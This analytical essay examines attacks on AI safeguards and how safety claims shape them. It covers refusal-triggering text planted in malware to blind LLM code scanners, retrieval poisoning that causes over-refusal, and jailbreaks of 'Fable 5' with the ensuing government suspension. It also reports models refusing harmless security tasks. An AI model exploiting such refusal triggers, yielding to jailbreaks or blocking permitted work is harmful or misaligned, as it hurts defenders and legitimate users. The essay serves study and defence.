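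At 1,000 comments, some of the most advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare warns that this could stop an automated scanner from blocking the code, even though the model had not misjudged it.

Researchers studied deliberately triggered refusals before the 2026 malware appeared, treating them as a *denial-of-service attack*, which makes a service unusable instead of breaking into it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short pieces of text that make a safeguard block harmless requests. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta lets anyone download, block over 97% of them. The researchers could inspect the classifier's parameters, which made the search much easier. Without that access, their attacks blocked fewer than 16% of requests to GPT-4o, and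 text developed against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defences. Both reduced the attack's success, but they left the classifier catching less than 30% of unsafe requests while blocking more than 10% of safe ones. But the attacker must already be able to change what the victim sends to the model, for example by breaking into the victim's software, and someone with that much access may gain more by using it in other ways.

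*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs less access. Many chatbots look up relevant documents before they answer, and some of those documents come from pages that anyone can edit. Suo and colleagues planted forbidden requests in such a collection, worded so that the search would retrieve them in response to ordinary questions. Among questions that the system had answered before the attack, the planted text stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% in one standard set and 25% in another. The most vulnerable of the eight models tested on the first set, a small version of Llama 2, refused 97%.

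The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The weakness has evidently lasted, since JFrog found a version of it in current products in 2026.

### Whether the scanner or the safeguard is at fault

These attacks harm the people who rely on a guarded model. The developer's own systems keep working, and the attacker may not know or care which company made the model. The Hades comment would have had the same purpose against any scanner with strict safeguards. A refusal trigger therefore gives attackers a particular way to attack the developer's customers, but only an indirect reason to attack the developer. The developer could still lose business if security teams decide that its models are too easy to switch off.

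There is a good case that the scanner is at fault. Claude's interface labels refusals, so a scanner that treats one as a clean result is misreading the reply. Frichette therefore calls the test string an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to conventional tools, an isolated test machine or a person. He also recommends treating text designed to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign in itself.

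Conventional detection did work in June. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes six malicious packages that attackers uploaded in under a minute on 8 June. Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. One clue, which didn't depend on the comments in the code, was that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool. Cloudflare suggests removing comments before giving code to a model. That would have removed the Hades text, but not the message in the 2025 sample that Check Point found, which was in the program's data.

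If a scanner treats refusals as unresolved and sends those packages for a second check, the extra work depends on how often the model refuses harmless ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scanner checks 10,000 packages a day, of which ten are malicious, and all ten carry text that triggers a refusal. If the model also refuses 0.1% of the harmless packages, about 20 need a second check and half of them are malicious, so the trigger has made the malware easier to find. If the model refuses 5% of the harmless packages, about 510 need a second check and only one in 51 is malicious. A developer that accepts more false positives therefore makes the scanner's job harder, even when the scanner is well designed.

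The case against strict refusals is stronger when defenders are short of time. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses its title phrase for the delay that safeguards impose on legitimate security work. Its example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which an OpenAI model broke into during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's main hosted model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The refusal delayed the company's response even though nobody misread it as a clean result, and most organisations couldn't have changed models so quickly.

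Handing refusals to a person doesn't remove this problem. *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) points out that the handover takes time, and that delay may be all the attacker needs. Bianco wants security teams to control the safeguards on their own tools and be able to lift some of them temporarily. An open-weight model already allows this, and a scanner could keep one in reserve for files the main model refuses.

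A developer that hosts its own model can't lift safeguards for everyone who claims to be a defender, because attackers would make the same claim. Anthropic instead runs an exemption programme for security professionals. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's angry account of being stopped by a safeguard after Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product. The flaw needed a one-line fix, but applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several working days, handing over identity documents and giving up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps customer data, with no guarantee of approval.

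## Safety claims as a challenge to people who break models for sport or research

Hobbyists and researchers who try to defeat a model's safeguards often have no use for the output those safeguards block. A developer's claim that its model is hard to break may encourage them, because they get more credit for beating a safeguard its developer calls strong than for beating one nobody vouched for.

Developers tend to hope that a safety commitment will deter adversarial users rather than attract them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, argued in 2025 that no system is perfect but that enough effort "deters a lot of people", according to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM. Both effects can occur at once, and the balance depends on how much credit the safety claim adds to breaking the model.

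In an invented example that leaves out the risk of being caught, an attack with a 50% chance of success, credit worth 100 and an effort of 10 has an expected gain of 40 (0.5 × 100 − 10). If better safeguards cut the chance to 5% and raised the effort to 40, the credit would have to be worth 1,600, sixteen times as much, for the attack to be equally attractive. A robustness claim therefore attracts these attackers most when the safeguards are weaker than the claim suggests, or when the public accepts an easy win as proof that the claim was false.

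### Curiosity, fun and credit

The most detailed early evidence on motives comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

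Most of the 28 people attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described starting with an idle question and getting absorbed in trial and error for an hour or two. Between 7 and 13 were also worried about harm. One of these wanted people to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control. For this person at least, a developer's apparent confidence was a reason to attack.

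When Inie and colleagues asked directly about outside rewards, many interviewees mentioned social credit or attention on social media. But they could get attention without defeating a safeguard. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post showing ChatGPT rewriting the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

Rules do matter to this group, because a model that refuses nothing offers no challenge. One interviewee defined the activity as getting a model to do something its creators did not want, and the most common metaphor was breaking into a fortress. However, ChatGPT, Bing and Bard all had restrictions in early 2023, so the need for rules doesn't explain why anyone would single out an unusually safety-committed developer.

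The study covers people who shared their methods openly and said they meant no harm. One interviewee thought the active community on Twitter was at most a dozen people at the time. Red teaming, or attacking models to find their weaknesses, has since become a profession. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Their motives ranged from studying the jailbreaks that people use in practice to filling technical or regulatory gaps. The two studies recruited different kinds of people, so they can't show that motives have changed. But a collection of test prompts can be used on more than one model, which gives its makers less reason to care about any one developer's claims.

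Some jailbreakers also object to safeguards on principle. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who told VentureBeat that they had started jailbreaking only about nine months before the interview, with no earlier experience. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes Pliny as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who favour openness, and as someone who refuses to "lobotomize" models for the sake of safety. A person with these views might be especially keen to break the model with the strictest safeguards.

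### What Pliny claimed about Fable 5

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", but its detailed claims were more modest. It wrote in the same announcement that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and it predicted in its technical report on the model that the cybersecurity safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

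Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful information from the model about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published screenshots and what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

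Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic relies on separate classifiers to stop the most dangerous uses, and its review of recent activity found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to obtain dangerous content.

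Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "jailbreak". If it means getting a model to answer something it was trained to refuse, Pliny's genuine screenshots may well qualify. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for attacks that get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The new classifiers Anthropic announced for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. They don't cover psychological manipulation, so the model's own refusals may have been the main safeguard there, and Pliny may have bypassed them.

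Anthropic's standard is the better guide to danger. The company's launch documents already focused on universal jailbreaks, so it did not invent the standard in response to Pliny. But it used the word "jailbreak" inconsistently, with its spokesperson first saying that Pliny's examples did not show a jailbreak at all and the company calling the reported cases minor jailbreaks by the end of June.

Other testers' counts also depend on definitions. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day in tests by the security firm 0DIN. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks, and none got the model to comply with a harmful cybersecurity request. Both results could be right, because the partner tested only single requests about cyberattacks.

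0DIN had earlier found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, compared with the 11 for Fable 5. The news that Schneier relayed mentions that Fable 5 was "jailbroken" immediately, but omits that it was, by this measure, far harder to jailbreak than the models before it.

### Whether safety claims add attempts

Pliny's attack doesn't show that Anthropic's claims attracted it. Inie and colleagues noted that public exposés appeared within hours whenever a major technology company released a new language model. Fortune (2023) described hobbyists who attacked ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, and who used a website to vote each other's jailbreaks up or down. A related newsletter had several thousand followers. Jailbreakers could already earn credit from one another, whichever company's model they attacked. Given this history, one would expect someone to claim a jailbreak soon after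 the launch of any prominent model, as happened with Fable 5.

Fable 5 was also the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, so its novelty, its capability and the safety claims all gave people reasons to attack it at once. Pliny would probably have tried even without the safety claims, since Latent Space credits Pliny with jailbreaking every leading model.

Official testers also examine models from several developers. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). These chatbots have very different safety records, so the office evidently didn't choose them for a reputation for safety.

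Some evidence suggests that difficulty puts hobbyists off. Most of the amateurs whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. In 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs needed five days just to adapt one existing jailbreak to the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic ran a private competition to break Fable 5, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic then continued the work as testing paid by the hour, partly to keep participants engaged in such a hard task. If credit for beating a difficult model were a strong enough motive, hourly pay should have been less necessary.

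A safety claim may affect how much publicity a jailbreak gets more than how many people attempt one. Hall's title contrasts the one Fable 5 jailbreak that made headlines with the 11 that 0DIN already had. That fits the idea that a safety claim makes a successful jailbreak more valuable, but a new and unusually capable model would have been newsworthy without the claim.

Strict safeguards might also create attackers by annoying people. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of attack researchers at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks that touched on cybersecurity, such as reading a blog post. Anthropic lists bug-bounty work among the activities it intends Fable 5 to block. Some of the people best able to find a jailbreak therefore have a practical reason to look for one. However, this is an effect of false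 positives, and a developer could cause it without making any public promise about safety.

A developer could measure the effect of its safety claims by using its own logs to compare attempted attacks per user just before and just after it announced that an unchanged model was hard to break. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion that safety claims give some people an extra reason to attack, while novelty and capability seem sufficient to explain most of the attention from hobbyists.

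### How paid challenges turn attacks into tests

A developer can try to use this interest by inviting people to attack its model. It chooses the target, defines what counts as success and pays for methods that work. Participants still get a puzzle and some credit, and the developer learns about weaknesses directly from them.

Anthropic ran such an exercise for the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any jailbreaking technique. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, an average of about 16 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak.

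The version they attacked was not practical to sell. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% and was about as robust, but Anthropic based that finding on artificial tests rather than a repeat of the human exercise. In a later post, Anthropic reported that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

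In February 2025, Anthropic also opened a public demonstration with eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and challenged people to pass every level with one jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that an interface bug let participants, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model. While the bug lasted, a screenshot of a completed level didn't prove that someone had jailbroken the model, so even a challenge with clear rules can produce misleading evidence of success.

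Anthropic ran a two-part bug bounty for Fable 5 with the security company Gray Swan. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only the private part used Fable 5.

| Exercise | Model attacked | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers exercise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 183 participants, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
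| Fable 5 bounty, public part, to 5 June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Fable 5 bounty, private part | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |

The launch announcement cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing as evidence for Fable 5's safeguards, without mentioning that most of the attempts were on another model. The private result adds little evidence. At the public part's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes, so the private part would probably have produced none even if Fable 5 was no harder to break than the modified Opus 4.8.

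The same figures may explain why Anthropic started paying by the hour. The public part took about 500 hours of effort per successful jailbreak. For participants to average $50 an hour, the prize for each jailbreak would have to be about $25,000, and most participants would still receive nothing.

The rules of a challenge also affect how much its result means. Anthropic notes that participants in the Fable 5 bounty couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards therefore made a large difference even against an attacker that could retry.

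Experts made faster progress than the crowd. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an automated attack, but the institute could not yet get complete attacks reliably. The bounty rewarded completed tasks, so a participant who got equally far might have won nothing, and the results would not have shown that progress. The institute's record with earlier models also shows that failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't mean none exists.

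Challenges also complicate any count of attacks. Anthropic invited the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty. A safety-committed developer that runs many challenges will record more attempts than one that runs none, and these extra attempts make its models safer.

Some of the most prominent jailbreakers won't take part on a company's terms. Latent Space reports that Pliny turned down Anthropic's challenge, although Pliny had evidently tried the demonstration. People who want their methods public have little reason to share them privately, and money may not change their minds.

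### When a finding becomes public before a fix

Reporting a jailbreak privately gives the developer time to check it and prepare a fix, while posting it first lets anyone copy it in the meantime. Published details about the safeguards may also help with later attacks. The system prompt that Pliny published allegedly described Fable 5's classifiers, its refusal logic and what happens after a block.

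The developer also cannot establish the facts before the news spreads. Anthropic had to examine Pliny's screenshots while the claim was already circulating, and its explanation about separate classifiers was much harder to fit into a headline. Pressure to fix a problem quickly can also hurt ordinary users. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June blocks more harmless coding requests than its predecessor.

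How much a developer loses depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. If it gives only information that is easy to find elsewhere, the damage is mainly to the developer's reputation. A public universal jailbreak would give criminals a working method that they didn't have to develop themselves.

There is a reasonable case for publishing jailbreaks anyway. Inie and colleagues describe how jailbreakers' public collections became a resource for developers, who urgently needed help finding weaknesses. Developers update their models constantly, so a published jailbreak may soon stop working. One interviewee argued that people had to know about prompt injection because it had no fix and made some products too dangerous to build. But someone had complained to another interviewee that writing about jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

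When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. The programme gives people who want the problem fixed a private way to report it, but it is less attractive to those who want recognition, unless Anthropic lets them publish their findings afterwards.

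## Broken safety promises as leverage over a developer

A jailbreaker who wants credit has achieved that goal once people have seen the jailbreak. Others can use the same failure to pressure the developer for something, such as a change of policy or a say in its next release. A public safety promise may help them, because it tells everyone what to expect of the developer and makes a visible failure more damaging.

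How much leverage they have depends on L, the developer's loss if the failure becomes public:

L = h + b − g

Here h is the damage the failure would do to any developer, b is the extra damage from having promised that it wouldn't happen, and g is the damage the developer avoids because people trust its record. It makes sense for a developer to meet any demand that costs less than L, if doing so keeps the failure out of the news or ends the coverage.

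In a hypothetical example, a failure would cost any developer $2 million, and a critic demands a change that costs $5 million. A developer that has made no safety promises refuses, because the change costs more than the failure. For a developer that has made one, breaking the promise adds $6 million to the cost of a failure, for a total of $8 million, so it gives in. But if trust in its safety record reduces that total by $4 million, a failure costs $4 million, less than the change, and it refuses.

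The critic also has to find a failure. If the chance of finding one is 60% at the developer without a promise, that developer's expected loss is $1.2 million (0.6 × $2 million). If good safeguards cut the chance to 10% at the developer with a promise, its expected loss is $0.8 million (0.1 × $8 million), even without trust to soften the loss. A developer that makes a promise and keeps it may therefore be less exposed than one that never makes a promise.

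### Boycotts of well-regarded companies

Researchers have studied the balance between b and g in other industries. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on corporate boycotts to test whether the good name a company gains by presenting itself as socially responsible protects it from activists or is a liability. The evidence favoured the second idea. According to a review by Sharon Gilad in Jotwell, a company was more likely to face a boycott if it had a better reputation or had announced more socially responsible activities in the previous six months.

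King and McDonnell offer two explanations. A reputation for responsibility creates expectations, so conduct that contradicts it is more noticeable and harms the company's image more. Activists also want attention for their causes, and targeting a well-regarded company gets them more of it. By the second explanation, a company can become a target without breaking any promise.

The announcements resemble safety promises more closely than general reputation does. Gilad points out that reputation mainly reflects profits and commercial success, and that activists' preference for visible companies was already known. The result for announcements is more surprising but harder to interpret, because companies may make announcements in response to pressure. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that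 activists often targeted were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on social responsibility. A company that expects a boycott might take the same steps, which could then appear to have attracted the boycott.

In the same study, McDonnell and colleagues describe how published commitments create leverage. A responsibility report makes a company's priorities public, so outsiders can more easily point out where its conduct falls short. They found that companies with these reports and committees became more receptive to later demands, as measured by their responses to shareholder proposals on social issues. One example is Nike, which activists accused of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s to the 1990s. It resisted for years, then adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and began issuing an annual responsibility report in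 2001. Over two decades, it conceded to all but two of its shareholders' social proposals.

Boycotts seem to work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. King explains in *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. The Kellogg School of Management summarises his data on 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, about 25% of which won a concession. Boycotts of highly admired companies attracted more media attention than boycotts of companies with a poor reputation or none.

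That last result is also a reason for caution, because King's data include only boycotts reported in five national newspapers. If newspapers are more likely to cover a boycott of an admired company, the sample will contain too many admired companies, even if activists choose their targets without regard to reputation.

Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* covers a sample of 221 companies that had faced publicised boycotts. The highly reputable ones generally increased their charitable giving by up to 30%. This shows that they felt threatened, but giving to charity isn't the same as fixing what the activists complained about. An AI developer under similar pressure might fund safety research or publish a new pledge without changing the model.

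A company's behaviour in earlier disputes may matter as much as its image. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists are most likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to past challenges. Receptive companies are likely to concede easily, while resistant ones provoke the anger a campaign needs to recruit supporters. Companies in between offer neither advantage. McDonnell and colleagues tested this on activists' dealings with 300 large companies over fifteen years.

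A safety-committed AI developer could be at either end of that range. It might fix every reported jailbreak promptly, or insist that the reports are wrong. If the pattern holds for AI, prompt fixes would attract people who want changes, and denials would attract people who want a public fight.

Some of this research predicts that a good reputation makes a company a less likely target for activists. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) formally models an activist's choice between two companies. When the companies are in different industries, the activist tends to choose the one with the weaker reputation or the one whose reputation is more sensitive to damage. A developer with a reputation for safety may therefore be a less attractive target because its record is good, but a more attractive one if it depends heavily on that record.

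### Data breaches and superficial responsibility

Boycotts are public campaigns, so they are only loosely comparable to attacks on an AI model. Data breaches are a closer comparison. D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) combined public records of breaches with outside ratings of companies' social performance in *Too Good to Be True*. Roddel (2020) reports in *Firms perceived to fake social responsibility become targets for hackers, study shows* that the breaches were at 189 companies between 2005 and 2010.

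Companies with poor social records were no more likely than others to suffer a breach, but those with strengths in areas peripheral to their business, such as philanthropy and recycling, were more likely to. The risk was higher if they also had serious problems elsewhere. UDaily's *Hackers target fake corporate social responsibility* adds that companies that built social responsibility into their core business, for example through eco-friendly products, tended to have fewer breaches.

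D'Arcy and colleagues think some hackers punish companies for trying to look better than they are. Corey Angst, one of the researchers, told Roddel that when a company acts "holier-than-thou", any small misstep could trigger an attack.

The breach data can't confirm this, because they show which companies suffered breaches but not why the attackers chose them. The study's pattern could arise even if no hacker paid attention to a company's image. A company that advertises its charity while neglecting its staff may also neglect its computer security. Disgruntled employees, whom UDaily mentions among the possible attackers, have grievances whether or not the company gives to charity. A company with responsible practices throughout its business may simply be well managed, and so harder to break into.

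By contrast, Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* that data breaches were less likely at socially responsible companies with smaller boards and more financial expertise. In the year after a breach, shares in the affected companies returned 3.5% less than expected.

*Are the good spared?* (Bamiatzi, Dowling and colleagues, 2023) examined 230 companies after their first recorded breach and found that the breach significantly hurt the financial performance of those with low responsibility scores. The effect was strongest in industries that sell to consumers. A good record seems to have protected companies more than the expectations it raised hurt them.

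Bamiatzi and colleagues' measure of responsibility may hide the companies most at risk, though. They subtracted each company's concerns from its strengths, so a company with five of each scores zero, the same as a company with none. Only the first has the mixed record that D'Arcy and colleagues link to breaches. A study using this score could find that responsibility protects companies on average and still miss a higher risk of breaches among hypocritical ones.

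Both effects can also follow the same kind of accident. Bamiatzi and colleagues cite two studies of oil spills. One found that corporate philanthropy softened the consequences, while the other found that the media were more likely to report accidents at greener companies and were no less critical of them.

Cause and effect may run in the other direction here too. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* predicts that companies will invest in social responsibility as a buffer against future breaches. If the companies most worried about breaches invest the most, responsibility and breaches will tend to occur together, whatever hackers think of the company.

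### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is the difference between peripheral and embedded responsibility. A safety pledge on a website is peripheral if the developer's models are easy to misuse, whereas a safeguard that works is embedded in the product. A developer with a pledge and weak safeguards is the easiest to embarrass and, if D'Arcy and colleagues are right about hackers' motives, should also attract the most resentment.

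The resemblance is also weaker because an AI developer's safety promise usually concerns the same safeguards that an attacker has to beat. A recycling programme has no effect on how hard it is to steal a company's data, so researchers can at least try to separate the company's image from its security. If attackers avoid an AI developer that keeps its promises, they may respect it, or they may just find its models too difficult to break.

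The attackers also differ. Activists who organise a boycott want a concession or publicity, and they need public support. A jailbreaker can work alone with an ordinary account, which makes finding a failure much easier. But most criminals gain nothing from embarrassing a developer, and a fraudster who has found a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it quiet. The corporate studies are therefore useful for understanding critics, rivals and publicity-seekers, but of little use for understanding people who want to use a model for crime.

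There are also too few leading AI developers for a statistical comparison like those in the studies, which sampled 177 to 300 companies. The evidence for AI therefore has to come from individual cases. Two such cases involved Anthropic in 2026.

### The dropped commitment to pause

The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

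The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Thezvi also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

Anthropic's main reply was that its competitors had made no such commitment. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A statement quoted by Firstpost also blamed the lack of effective regulation. In GovAI's summary of the company's argument, some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had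 worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The reply is a reasonable argument against making the commitment, but a weaker defence for breaking it. A promise to pause is hard to keep mainly when competitors don't pause, so Anthropic gave up the promise in the kind of situation where it would have mattered most. In its favour, Anthropic announced the change openly, whereas officially keeping the promise while ignoring it would have deceived people.

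The change also concerned when Anthropic would build and release more powerful models, not what its existing models would refuse. Less than four months later, it launched Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic's conduct on pausing didn't match its claims, but this wasn't true of its conduct on misuse. It is unknown whether the change brought Anthropic more attackers.

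Dropping a promise reduces one kind of leverage over a developer. Anthropic was criticized for dropping its commitment to pause, but nobody can now accuse it of breaking that commitment. Holding companies to their promises thus has the unwelcome side effect of giving them a reason to drop those promises. Gilad makes a similar complaint about boycotts, which press responsible companies to do still more but give irresponsible ones little reason to improve.

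### The suspension of Fable 5

The second case began with a jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then used a series of prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White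 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The rest happened within a day. The first entry below comes from a government official and the second from a source at Anthropic:

| Friday 12 June (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
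| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. This directive barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

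Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

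Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable 5's results with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit for the one flaw. On these results, the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to the Mythos class, though this doesn't prove that it could never have revealed anything worse.

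The company nevertheless trained its new classifier to block the technique. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So the classifier probably did little to hinder attackers, and it caused more false positives for honest programmers during routine coding and debugging.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The public had had access to Fable 5 for less than four days before losing it for nearly three weeks.

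### The government's reasons and outside opinion

Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness". By this account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated.

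The two accounts disagree more about how Anthropic should have responded than about the jailbreak itself. Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow, and the company's later tests supported this. But officials had to decide within about a day, before those tests were finished, and they were worried about a model with unusual hacking abilities. Pausing it briefly would have been a cautious choice, although the 90-minute deadline gave Anthropic little time to examine the evidence.

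Nolan also relays a report from unnamed sources that officials had a more serious suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access with the company. The order would be easier to understand if the suspicion was correct, but there is no public evidence that it was.

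Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. She thought the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask, and the model had answered as it should. Anthropic had given her the report, so her involvement wasn't entirely independent, but her reading agrees with Anthropic's test results. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

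Others criticised the method. Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. That would be bad for safety. Anthropic had told the government about the release in advance and still lost the model three days after launch.

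Politics may have influenced the export controls. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to possible use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls, but he had repeatedly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering about AI. If the dispute did influence the order, the company suffered for keeping a safety commitment rather than for breaking one.

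### How much the safety promise explains

The suspension shows how much damage a narrow jailbreak can do. Anthropic lost the use of its most capable public model, and its customers lost access without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, pointed out that UK hospitals and companies had been using it.

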